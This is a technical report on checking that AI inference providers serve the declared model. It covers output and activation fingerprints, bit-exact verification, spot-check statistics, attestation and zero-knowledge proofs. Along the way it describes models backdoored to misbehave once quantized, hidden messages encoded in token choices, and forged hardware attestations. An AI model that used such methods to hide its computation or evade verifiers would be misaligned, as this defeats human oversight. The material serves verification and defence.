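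Setting the threshold requires judging which differences are acceptable. On one of the three models, the same weights run with Hugging Face's software differed from the reference about as much as a version with a quantized cache. The team left the Hugging Face runs out of its honest group. A verifier that included them would accuse fewer honest hosts but miss more faults.

At temperature zero there are no random draws to recreate, so a customer can check any host of an open model without the host's cooperation. In November 2025 the team checked five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts for each. Groq's replies were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of the 8-bit version it advertised. Replies from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much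 of the gap.

A dishonest host could run the real model only for requests at temperature zero. To check ordinary traffic, the verifier needs the seeds and the provider's sampling method. According to the ICML 2026 version of *DiFR*, a verifier can later check any request in the log if the provider records this information.

Token-DiFR can also flag honest quantization as tampering if the verifier uses a full-precision model as the baseline. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level*, a paper from an ICML 2026 workshop, tested it against an attack in which somebody trains a model to behave normally at full precision and maliciously once a host quantizes it. The tests covered three small models, two 4-bit formats and three kinds of malicious behaviour. With a trusted full-precision copy as the baseline, Token-DiFR flagged even honest 4-bit deployments as adversarial. When the researchers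 used a clean 4-bit model instead, the false alarms stopped and Token-DiFR still flagged every tampered model.

The original alarms correctly flagged the execution if the provider had promised full precision, but it would be a mistake to treat them as evidence of malice. A verifier should therefore use a reference in the number format that the provider declares, which requires a clean model in that format.

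### Compact records of a model's internal numbers

A quantized model usually picks the same token as the original, even though its activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes, are different. Activations are far too large to send with every reply, so the provider has to send a compressed fingerprint of them.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider record the 128 largest activations in the last layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding disturbs the largest activations least. It treats each activation's position and value as a point on a graph, and stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, calculated in whole numbers to avoid further rounding. This takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for storing all the last-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B.

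The verifier recomputes the activations, reads the provider's values off the polynomial and compares the two. The main test counts how many of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its rough size, and rejects the reply if more than 38 do. When Ong and colleagues varied an honest provider's chips and software, they never found more than 28 differences. When they added a hidden prompt, they found at least 67, even when the prompt was just a short instruction to praise tacos. The method made no errors in their tests, but they warn that its margin for telling 8-bit from 16-bit computation is small and that slight further training of a model would be harder to detect.

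Karvonen and colleagues' Activation-DiFR compresses the activations with a random matrix instead. The provider and the verifier generate the same matrix from a shared seed and multiply the activations by it, which turns thousands of numbers into a few. The distance between two of these short lists is roughly proportional to the distance between the full sets of activations. Activation-DiFR needed 0.375 bytes per token to detect a quantized cache in Llama 3.1 8B almost perfectly, while TOPLOC needed 0.75. Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32 to reach slightly lower accuracy when the provider and verifier had different chips and ran a model that was harder to check.

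The table shows how the two DiFR methods did on that harder model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The scores include only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches. The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens.

| Fault | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 1.000 with 1,000 tokens | 1.000 with 4 tokens |
| 8-bit cache | 0.930 with 3,000 tokens | 0.929 with 8 tokens |
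| Wrong seed | 0.998 with 100 tokens | 0.506 with 16 tokens |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.498 with 10,000 tokens | 0.507 with 16 tokens |

Token-DiFR missed the small change in temperature because its honest group included replies from different chips, which varied too much. When the provider and the verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

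Activation-DiFR does badly on the last two faults for a more basic reason. Activations show that the right model processed a text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could generate the reply with a cheaper model, run the right model over the finished text once, and send valid fingerprints. TOPLOC has the same gap. Karvonen and colleagues argue that running the right model uses up the saving from cheating. But they also report that processing a finished text is three to five times faster than generating it, so some of the saving may remain. Clients that rely on fingerprints should also ask for seeds and check the sampling.

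### Matching every bit

If a check tolerates small differences, an operator could hide things in them. It could encode a secret message in its choice between tokens that are almost equally likely, or run undeclared work alongside the declared requests. This worries people who design verification for international AI agreements, where the operator of a data centre may be a rival government.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, removes the tolerance by predicting the rounding. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran ordinary, unmodified serving software on NVIDIA chips and found that the results only look random. They repeat bit for bit if the verifier knows five facts:

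- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format used
- how the provider divided the model among chips
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each step

The first four rarely change while a service is running, and the fifth adds one whole number to the log at each step. The contents of the other requests in the batch made no difference in any experiment. The exception was a few kernels for quantized weights, which add partial results in whatever order they arrive. For this reason, one of the models tested, Kimi-K2-Thinking, gave different results on repeated runs.

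The verifier doesn't need the same chip either. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how four NVIDIA chips round numbers. It exactly reproduced each chip's results for one type of block in the small model Qwen3-4B. In a test of the other main type of block, all 71 million intermediate values matched. The provider could log a hash of one late activation tensor (an array of numbers), and the verifier would check that its own hash matched.

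Rounding errors then become evidence about the provider's equipment. If a provider secretly adds requests to a batch, the order in which numbers are summed can change, which can alter the last digits of the declared replies. This doesn't always work, because some batch sizes lead to the same order, and the differences often vanished with long prompts. Batch-invariant kernels make replies easy to repeat, but they also make it impossible to infer the batch size from the replies, so an inspector looking for hidden work might prefer ordinary kernels.

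The program works only for NVIDIA chips and does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most of the leading models are of this type. Cankaya expects that adding them will require no new kinds of arithmetic.

### How many replies to check

Checking everything would roughly double the amount of computing in the worst case, so most proposals rely on spot checks. If a fraction p of replies is bad and the verifier checks k replies chosen at random, the probability that all k are good is (1 − p)^k. The probability of catching at least one bad reply is

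P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 5% of replies are bad, 59 random checks have a 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95.2% chance of finding at least one. If 1% are bad, a 95% chance takes 299 checks, and in general it takes about 3/p, where p is the fraction of replies that are bad. The total number of replies hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the number of checks, so 59 checks work about as well for a million replies as for ten thousand.

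This assumes that a check always detects a bad reply. If it succeeds only half the time, the client needs 119 checks instead of 59. A short reply may contain too few tokens for Token-DiFR to classify it. The provider must also log its seeds and fingerprints before it learns which replies the verifier will pick. Otherwise, it can prepare a clean record for only those replies.

Cankaya calculates how much computation it would take to catch a provider that misreports 0.1% of its records. Checking 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens each gives a 96% chance of catching it. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, the raw arithmetic would take about three server processors a day, and imitating the chip's rounding would probably multiply that by at least ten.

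However, the calculation takes the 3,200 sequences from 50 batches of 64. If the provider cheated on whole batches, this would amount to only 50 independent checks, with a 5% chance of catching the cheating. The auditor should therefore pick sequences one by one from across the log.

Spot checks work well against a provider that cuts costs, because it has to cheat often to save much, but they work badly against rare, targeted tampering. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) makes this point about checking random parts of a quantized model file. If somebody has altered m of the N parts, checking k parts finds an alteration with probability at most km/N. The same bound applies to replies. If an intruder changes one threat rating among 10,000, an auditor who checks 59 has a 0.6% chance of seeing it. The defence ministry receives only a few ratings a day and may close a port because of one,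 so it should ask for a rerun of every rating it intends to act on.

### Clients too small to run the model

A client may have an open model's weights but lack the machines to run it. One solution is to hire two providers and compare their answers. If the answers differ, the client has to find out which is wrong without repeating the whole computation.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), in *Refereed delegation of computation*, showed how a weak client can do this. A program runs as a series of steps, each of which turns one state of the machine into the next. If two providers begin in the same state and finish in different ones, there must be a first step where they part. A referee, who can be the client, finds it by binary search:

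1. Each provider commits to its intermediate states by hashing them.
2. The referee compares the two hashes for the state halfway through. If they match, the providers part in the second half. If not, they part in the first.
3. The referee repeats this with the half that contains the disagreement until one step remains. A computation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds.
4. The referee runs that single step and sees whose result is wrong.

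The client is sure to get the correct result if at least one provider is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to neural networks, for both training and inference. It narrows a dispute to one training or inference step, then to one operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. Each stage has few enough hashes that the providers can send them in longer lists, which takes fewer rounds than repeated halving. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model.

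Two honest providers must produce results that match bit for bit, or the referee will mistake a rounding difference for dishonesty. Verde therefore comes with a library, RepOps, that makes different chips add numbers in the same order. On NVIDIA A100 chips, RepOps added 58% to the running time of a Llama model with one billion weights and 98% for one with eight billion. The tested version handles only 32-bit numbers and models that fit on one chip, while commercial services mostly use fewer bits and many chips. *TAO* (2025) avoids the need for exact agreement by accepting results within error bounds calculated for each operation. However, it settles some disputes by a vote of a small committee, and in those cases the guarantee again depends on an honest majority.

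If both providers are dishonest and return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute and the client accepts that answer. This can happen even if the providers don't conspire. Two resellers may buy from the same supplier, as the three shadow services with nearly identical results may have done, or two hosts may share a data centre with the same fault. The client should look for providers with as little in common as possible.

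Cryptographers have built systems for private inference, in which a provider computes on a prompt that it cannot read. A client that uses one may also be able to verify the model with little extra work. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, add three test tokens at random positions in the hidden prompt and set up the computation so that these tokens do not affect the rest. For comparison, a trusted party has already published the logits that the real model gives for many such tokens. The provider can't tell which tokens are the test, so it can't use the real model only for them. Harmless rounding shifted the logits by a total distance of at most 11, while a single step of further training shifted them by at least 471.

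A provider that skipped just one of the other tokens would still usually pass. A second version of the method therefore adds hidden noise to all of them and checks the results for its effect. This version took about 22 seconds per token on Llama-2-7B, a small model by current standards. That is about 15 times faster than zkLLM, a zero-knowledge proof system, but a 100-token reply would still take more than half an hour. The fast version also splits the work between two parties and fails if they collude.

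### When the weights are secret

The defence ministry cannot use any of these methods by itself, because the ally will not hand over the weights. Hiring a second provider would mean giving the weights to another company. The two governments would need an auditor they both accept, perhaps a team from a third country working on the ally's premises. The auditor would check the weights against the published commitment, then rerun the computation for replies the ministry chose and report whether the results match.

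Such an auditor would see the ally's weights and hidden prompts, as well as the ministry's confidential incident reports. The ally would worry about leaks, and the ministry would worry that the auditor was too close to the ally. A match would also not show whether the model has a backdoor. If the governments cannot agree on an auditor, they will have to rely on hardware attestation or on a mathematical proof that the ministry can check without the weights.

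## Hardware attestation

An auditor on the ally's premises would check which software is running and which weights it has loaded. Some processors can produce signed evidence of the same facts, which the ministry can check without sending anybody. The evidence comes from a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from the machine's owner. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that one party (here, the ally) runs the chip, the manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data.

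On current servers, the protected environment is usually a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs under a control program called the hypervisor. Ordinarily, the hypervisor can read everything in the virtual machines it runs. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt a virtual machine's memory and are meant to stop the hypervisor from reading or changing it. The industry sells this as "confidential computing".

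### One request from start to finish

Suppose the ally runs its model in such an environment and the ministry wants a threat rating.

1. When the manufacturer makes the chip, it builds in a secret that the owner cannot read. The chip derives a signing key from this secret, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The ally starts the virtual machine with a measured boot, in which each stage of the start-up hashes the next one before handing over to it. The final hash is called the measurement.
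3. The serving software loads the weights and checks their hash. It also creates a new pair of keys for communication and keeps the private one inside the environment.
4. The ministry sends a challenge, which is a random number that it has never used before.
5. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the versions of its own firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip), and a hash of the challenge together with the environment's public key.
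6. The ministry checks the report.
7. The ministry encrypts its incident reports with the environment's public key. The software inside decrypts them, runs the model, and returns a signed and encrypted rating.

In step 2, a common rule for adding a piece of software s to the measurement m is

m′ = H(m ‖ H(s))

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Each value feeds into the next, so the final measurement depends on every piece of software and on the order in which they started. Software that starts later can add to the measurement but cannot set it back.

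The signed report then has the form

Sign(k, [m, v, H(n ‖ p)])

where k is the chip's signing key, v the firmware versions, n the ministry's challenge and p the environment's public key. The ministry follows the certificates from the chip's key up to the manufacturer's root key, which it already has, and verifies the signature. It looks for m in a published list of expected measurements and makes sure that the manufacturer has not withdrawn firmware version v. Finally, it recomputes H(n ‖ p). A report that the ally saved before changing its software would contain an older challenge and fail this test.

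The report includes the public key p because otherwise the ally could pass the challenge to an honest machine, return that machine's report, and answer from a different machine. When the ministry encrypts its data with p, only the environment that created p can read the data. If the software also signs a hash of each request and reply with its own key, the ministry has lasting evidence that the environment produced the rating.

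Joining attestation to TLS, the usual protocol for encrypted internet connections, has proved difficult. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection. None prevented an attack in which the client verifies a genuine server but encrypts its data to a compromised machine. Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp was among the products affected. The weakness is that a report identifies the server's software but not its location. The ministry could reduce the risk by agreeing with the ally on a short list of particular chips and refusing reports from any others.

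### From the software to the weights

A measured boot covers the software that starts the machine, but not the weights, which are stored in separate files. A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up two terabytes. Cai and colleagues describe how to extend the chain of checks to the weights. The measurement covers the core of the operating system, the first files it loads and its start-up options. One of those files contains a program that checks the rest of the disk, including the inference software, which then hashes the weights.

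If that software refuses to load any weights whose hash differs from the ally's published commitment c, the measurement m also indirectly fixes the weights. Cai and colleagues require the inference program to be open source so that others can confirm it refuses. The weights can stay secret. For a secret model, they treat the name as an alias for a particular hash, and clients can verify that the name always refers to the same hash.

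The attestation also needs to cover the hidden prompt, temperature, filters and router. If the ally's operators can send a new hidden prompt into the environment while it is running, they can change the replies without changing the measurement. The ministry should ask the ally to put these settings in the measured files, or have the software include a hash of them in every signed reply. A filter outside the environment could still withhold a signed reply, but it could not edit one unnoticed.

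The measurement is also taken at start-up, so an intruder who later exploits a bug in the serving software may take control of the environment without changing m. Software can also match its expected hash and still be badly designed. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* gives the example of an approved program with a function that exports the weights. Attestation would confirm that the approved program is running, even though that program can export the weights.

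### Adding the GPU

Large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have their own memory and lie outside the main processor's protection. NVIDIA's two recent generations of data-centre GPU, Hopper and Blackwell, have a confidential mode that extends this protection to them. The GPU starts in a protected state and produces its own signed report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted link to the main processor only after attestation succeeds. A client verifies the GPU's report together with the main processor's.

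The largest models need several GPUs, which exchange data through a switch. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested this arrangement on a server with eight NVIDIA B300 chips. They found that the host still runs the program that configures the switch, and that a client cannot yet get attestation for that program, its settings or the routes it sets up between GPUs. This doesn't matter for a model that fits on one GPU, but the leading models are much larger.

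### What protection costs

Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on one NVIDIA H100 with and without protection. Protection reduced output from 117 to 99 tokens per second (15.4%) with one request at a time, and from 971 to 943 (2.9%) with 64 requests at once. With 64 requests, it also increased the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. They regard the throughput figure for 64 requests as the one that providers care about, because a commercial service handles many requests at once.

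Later measurements vary widely. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two open models at fixed request rates. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, which they calculate relative to the slower, protected mode. Relative to normal operation, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%, which is the measure used here:

| Team | GPU | Conditions | Output lost |
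|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | H100 | one request at a time | 15.4% |
| Cai and colleagues | H100 | 64 requests at once | 2.9% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | H100 | 5 or 10 requests per second | 15.0% to 17.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | various models and settings | 13% to 27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | standard software | 30% to 40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | tuned software | 1% to 3% |

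The differences come mostly from how often the software moves data and commands between the main processor and the GPU. Yin and Wang found that a large matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its normal speed in confidential mode. They explain that access controls guard the GPU's memory, so the GPU does not have to encrypt and decrypt data as it calculates. But data moving between the two processors must be encrypted, and the transfer rate for a single program fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second.

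Small, frequent transfers slow down most because each one has a fixed overhead. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates a model generating text and sends the GPU about 181 commands at each step. Confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long. When they bundled the commands into one package, the slowdown shrank to 4%. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test by changing a single scheduling option, though many of their figures come from single runs.

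The 1% to 3% range comes from the company Confidential.ai and assumes careful tuning, so a provider that switches on confidential mode without this tuning should expect to lose more. Even the higher losses are smaller than the extra computation needed to re-run every reply. Attestation covers every reply without requiring a second party to have a copy of the weights.

### Releasing the key to the weights

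A developer may want its model to run on somebody else's machines without giving the machines' owner a usable copy. It can encrypt the weights and leave the key with a separate service, often called a key broker, which releases the key only to a machine that passes attestation. In 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs described a confidential inference system that protects both the client's data and the developer's weights in this way, keeping them encrypted until they reach an attested environment.

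In September 2026, the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed open standard for such arrangements. The manifest is a signed file that identifies the weights by their hash and lists the measurements of the software allowed to load them. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the exchange. The protected software first requests a single-use challenge from the broker, then returns attestation evidence that covers the challenge, its own measurement and a temporary public key. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, then encrypts the weights' key so that only this environment can decrypt it. The software must renew its permission at set intervals or stop serving and erase the key.

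The public demonstration shows much less than this. It runs the broker and the protected software as one ordinary Python program, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The broker released the placeholder when Imran Siddique of OPAQUE supplied an approved measurement and refused when the measurement was different. The accompanying 91 checks also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. These tests show that the rules work as written, but they do not test any hardware. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies.

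Key release mainly protects the developer. Siddique writes, "WCM protects the model from the customer." Key release gives the ministry no assurance about a model on the ally's own servers, because the ally trained the weights and can run an unencrypted copy however it likes. The ministry benefits indirectly, since an ally that trusts this protection might agree to place the model on the ministry's premises.

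### Privacy and integrity

Privacy here means that the host cannot read the client's data, and integrity means that the stated code and weights produced the reply. The same hardware can support both, but a service may offer privacy without integrity. For example, a provider could run a heavily quantized model in a sealed environment, and the client's prompts would stay secret while the answers got worse. Most products are marketed for privacy, so a client that wants evidence about the model has to look at what the measurements cover and who checks them.

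Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, announced in June 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for the model on a user's phone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements appear in a public log can read it. Apple can add entries to the log but cannot remove one without detection. It also promises to publish the software behind each entry within 90 days, so outside researchers can study the code that the phones accept. Model files have the same integrity protection as the code. This is a strong design for both integrity and privacy, but Apple's stated requirements all concern protecting user data, not the quality of the model.

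The main objection is that Apple both makes the chips and runs the service, two of the three roles that attestation is supposed to separate. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) argues that attestation gives users only limited guarantees here because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service for Gemini models, with AMD's protected environments on the main processors and Google's own chips for the model. Google publishes hashes of the server programs in a ledger, but checks the attestations itself, against internal reference values. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review by the security company NCC Group, trace the chain:

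- The phone's software contains a public key and encrypts the user's data under its protection.
- An internal Google service holds the matching private key and uses it only for servers with a valid authorisation token.
- A second internal service, which manages all of Google's computing tasks, issues the token after it has verified the server's attestation.

After 100 person-days of work, the reviewers concluded that the system protects users well against rogue employees. User data could still get out if Google "as a whole organization" decided to release it, for example by issuing tokens to a modified server. The reviewers consider this unavoidable, since whoever designs the chip could always build in a way to copy the data. The arrangement is reasonable for a user who trusts Google but worries about a dishonest administrator, but it offers little assurance to a client that suspects its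 provider of swapping the model, because the provider is also the verifier. When the service launched in November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

An outside verifier helps with this problem. NCC Group (2025) reviewed another Google product, Confidential Space, in a setup where Intel verifies the attestations, and found that this removed the need to trust Google implicitly.

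Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added confidential computing to its Model Vault service on 16 September 2026 at no extra charge. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere has registered the expected hardware and software values with Intel's verification service. The main selling point is that neither Cohere nor the cloud company can read a customer's data. A Cohere director says that every inference returns an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for each request or only when the environment starts. If it happens only at the start, a customer that doesn't trust Cohere needs other evidence that a later reply came from the machine that passed verification. Cohere plans to publish the serving software. Until then, outsiders can match the software's hash but can't tell what the code does.

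### Forged attestations

A server's memory sits on modules separate from the processor, so someone who can open the server can place a small device between the processor and the modules. Researchers published several attacks of this kind in 2025. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on an older generation of servers, and TEE.fail, which followed in October, worked on current ones. According to The Hacker News (2025), the TEE.fail device cost less than $1,000, and the researchers extracted secret attestation keys from some fully updated machines.

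Anyone who has such a key can sign a report with any contents, even if no protected environment exists. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how the TEE.fail team forged an Intel report full of nonsensical measurements that passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust. The extracted keys also let the team undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation and run AI workloads outside any protection. As Pogorelec points out, a verifier cannot tell from a valid signature whether the key is still in the chip or an attacker has it.

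Intel's official announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that its technology is not meant to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD took the same position and planned no firmware update. An update could not have solved the problem on Intel's chips anyway, because the weakness lies in the memory-encryption circuits.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a cheaper attack, using a device that takes minutes to install and is built from $159 worth of parts. The device makes the memory discard chosen updates, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. The encryption hides the contents of the memory but does not show whether they are up to date. On Intel TDX, the team started a virtual machine with software of its own choice and replaced the machine's measurement with that of a trusted one. The processor then signed the false report with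 its genuine key, so an attacker does not need to steal a key.

Other attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. Someone who controls the host can interfere with the chip's start-up so that important memory protections are never set, and can then change the protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) also covers Skyfall, which leaks data from AMD's protected machines by exploiting gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier flaw. AMD has listed Skyfall in the public register of vulnerabilities. Skyfall mainly threatens privacy, but a host that stole the environment's communication key could also impersonate the environment.

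When a manufacturer fixes a flaw with new firmware, attestation helps spread the fix, because clients can read the version number in the report and refuse machines that lack the update. Clients still have to trust the firmware itself. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents a demonstration with NVIDIA of how compromising the infrastructure under a model could affect its reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it.

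### Who keeps the machine

How much these attacks matter depends on who has the server. A reseller that rents machines from a large cloud company cannot open them and does not control the hypervisor, so a valid report is strong evidence that the reseller is running what it claims. A provider with its own data centre can open the machines and does control the hypervisor. The parts for DDRop cost very little compared with what a large provider could save by serving a cheaper model, but the fraud would need technicians who kept quiet, and an inspector might find the device.

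The ally is in an even better position to cheat because it owns the servers, can call on skilled engineers and admits no outside inspectors. If the ministry suspects the ally of deception, it should take little reassurance from a report produced by a machine in the ally's possession. The report is still useful against honest mistakes, such as loading an old version of the model, and against most intruders who break in over the network.

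Apple guards against physical attacks by controlling custody of its servers. It photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it and activating a tamper switch. The server gets the certificate that phones require only after several teams have checked it again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Apple (2025) has also issued an audit report on its controls over this process for the year to July 2025. The assurance comes from people who inspected the machines, because cryptography cannot show that nobody has opened a server.

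The two governments could borrow from this. They could put the server on the ministry's premises, with encrypted weights and a key broker that the ally controls. The ministry would have much less reason to fear a forged report, but the ally would have to accept that the ministry might physically attack the server to steal the weights. Alternatively, they could use a shared site, where both sides inspect the hardware before it is sealed, fit their own seals and cameras, and agree that neither may enter alone.

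With either option, both governments still depend on the manufacturer, which could certify a signing key that doesn't belong to a protected chip. They also need someone to vouch for what the hashes stand for. Independent engineers would have to review the serving software behind m, and the evaluators who tested the model could vouch for c. If only the ally vouches for c, a valid report shows that the weights are the ones the ally chose, but the ministry still doesn't know whether they are any good.

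## How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

Hardware evidence depends on the chip, its maker and the people with access to the machine. With a mathematical proof, the ally would keep its weights on its own server and send each rating with a proof file that the ministry could check on an ordinary computer. Solberg points out in *Sable* (2026) that such a proof rests on cryptographic assumptions alone, and that anyone can check it at any later time without the weights.

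### The statement

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the basic arrangement. The provider commits to a model once, then proves for each response that the committed model produced it. In the notation of the first section, the provider proves this statement:

there are weights W such that commit(W) = c and F(W, x, r) = y

The client knows the commitment c, the input x, the random numbers r and the reply y. Only W is secret.

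Solberg's version closes two loopholes. The seed for r depends on a random number the client chose, so the provider cannot pick a seed that gives the reply it wants. The statement also includes the rule for when a reply ends. Without that rule, a provider could cut a reply short and it would still pass as valid. The client also needs all of x, including any hidden prompt. If the ally wants to keep its prompt secret, it has to commit to the prompt as well, and the proof has to cover that commitment.

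A zero-knowledge proof has three properties:

- Completeness: a provider that ran the committed model as stated can produce a proof that the client accepts.
- Soundness: a provider whose statement is false cannot produce a proof that the client accepts, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the client learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true.

Soundness must guarantee more than the existence of weights W that match the commitment c. There are far more possible weight files than possible hashes, so almost any c has a matching file, even if nobody could ever find it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) therefore requires knowledge soundness, which means that the provider must actually have the matching weights.

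### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of matrix products, and checking a product takes much less work than computing it. Take two small matrices, with their rows separated by semicolons:

A = [1 2; 3 4]  B = [5 6; 7 8]

All arithmetic here is modulo 97, which means that only the remainder after division by 97 counts. For example, 100 becomes 3. Because 97 is prime, it is possible to divide by any number except 0. The provider claims that the product AB is C = [19 22; 43 50], and the client checks this as follows:

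1. The client picks a random vector v, with each entry between 0 and 96. Suppose it picks (10, 30).
2. It computes Bv = (36, 19), and from that A(Bv) = (74, 87).
3. It computes Cv and compares the two results.

The correct C also gives (74, 87). If the provider had sent 51 instead of 50 as the last entry, Cv would be (74, 20), and the client would reject it.

A wrong C seldom passes. Let D = C − AB, which has at least one non-zero entry if C is wrong. The test passes only if Dv = 0. Take a row of D with a non-zero entry, say (d₁, d₂) with d₂ ≠ 0. The test then requires

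d₁v₁ + d₂v₂ = 0

Whatever v₁ is, exactly one of the 97 possible values of v₂ satisfies this equation. The chance is therefore 1/97 for that row, and the other row cannot increase it. Two independent tests reduce the chance to at most 1/9,409, and a larger prime reduces it much further.

This test, known as Freivalds' algorithm, saves a lot of work on large matrices. Multiplying two 5,000 by 5,000 matrices the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications, while the check takes 75 million.

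The provider has to send C before it learns v. If it knew that v was (10, 30), it could change the second row of C to (46, 49). That row is wrong, but 46 × 10 + 49 × 30 gives 87, as it should. All the methods below also depend on the provider fixing its answer before it learns the random challenge.

This check alone is not enough for the ministry, because the client has to read both matrices and one of them contains the weights.

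### The sumcheck protocol

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, in which a row of one matrix meets a column of the other. With the row (3, 1, 4, 2) and the column (2, 5, 1, 4), the entry is

3×2 + 1×5 + 4×1 + 2×4 = 23

The sumcheck protocol lets a client verify such a total without adding up the terms. The provider labels the four positions 00, 01, 10 and 11 and turns each list into a polynomial that gives the right number at each label:

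a(s, t) = 3 + s − 2t
b(s, t) = 2 − s + 3t

At the label 01, for example, s = 0 and t = 1, so a = 1 and b = 5. (Most lists also need a term in s × t, which is zero here.) The polynomials have values at points that are not labels, such as a(10, 5) = 3. These extra values are useful because two lists that differ in a single place have polynomials that differ at almost every point, if the prime is large.

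The provider claims that the products a × b add up to 23 over the four labels. The protocol has one round for each variable:

1. The provider leaves s open, adds up the cases t = 0 and t = 1, and sends the result, p(s) = 11 + 3s − 2s².
2. The client checks that p(0) + p(1) = 11 + 12 = 23. It then picks a random value, s = 10, and computes p(10) = 35 (modulo 97). The claim is now that a(10, t) × b(10, t), added up over t = 0 and t = 1, gives 35.
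3. The provider sends q(t) = 90 + 55t − 6t².
4. The client checks that q(0) + q(1) = 90 + 42, which is 35 modulo 97. It picks t = 5 and computes q(5) = 21.

The remaining claim is that a(10, 5) × b(10, 5) = 21, which is true because the two values are 3 and 7. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds and also ends with a claim about a single point.

Suppose the provider claims a total of 24 instead. It has to send a false polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 24, such as 11 + 4s − 2s². Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so the false polynomial will almost certainly differ from the true one at the client's random s. At s = 10, the false polynomial gives 45, but the true sum is 35, so the provider has to send another false polynomial in the next round to support its claim of 45. At the end, the client compares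 the result with the true values of a and b.

With n rounds and polynomials of degree d, a false claim passes with probability at most nd divided by the number of possible challenges, which is 4/97 in the example. Solberg draws the challenges from about 2¹²⁴ possible values, so the probability is negligible even with 20 rounds.

### Opening one value of the weights

The client still needs the values of a and b at the final point. If b comes from the weights, the provider has to supply its value and prove that it fits the commitment. A plain hash of the weight file doesn't work here, because checking it requires the whole file. A polynomial commitment lets the provider prove one value at a time.

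In Solberg's system, the provider first encodes each column of weights with a Reed–Solomon code, an error-correcting code that here doubles the column's length. If two columns differ in even one weight, their encoded versions differ in at least about half of their positions. The provider then builds a Merkle tree by hashing the encoded data in small pieces, hashing those hashes in pairs, and repeating the pairing until only a few hashes remain. It publishes these last hashes. Anyone can later check one piece of the data against them using a short list of intermediate hashes.

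To prove a value, the provider repeatedly folds the stretched column in half, using a random challenge each time, until one number remains. The client spot-checks the weights at 153 random places. This catches even a single changed weight, because the code spreads every change over about half of the column.

### Turning a transformer into claims

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, alternates matrix products with steps that are not sums and products. The proof uses sumcheck for the matrix products and lookup tables for the other steps.

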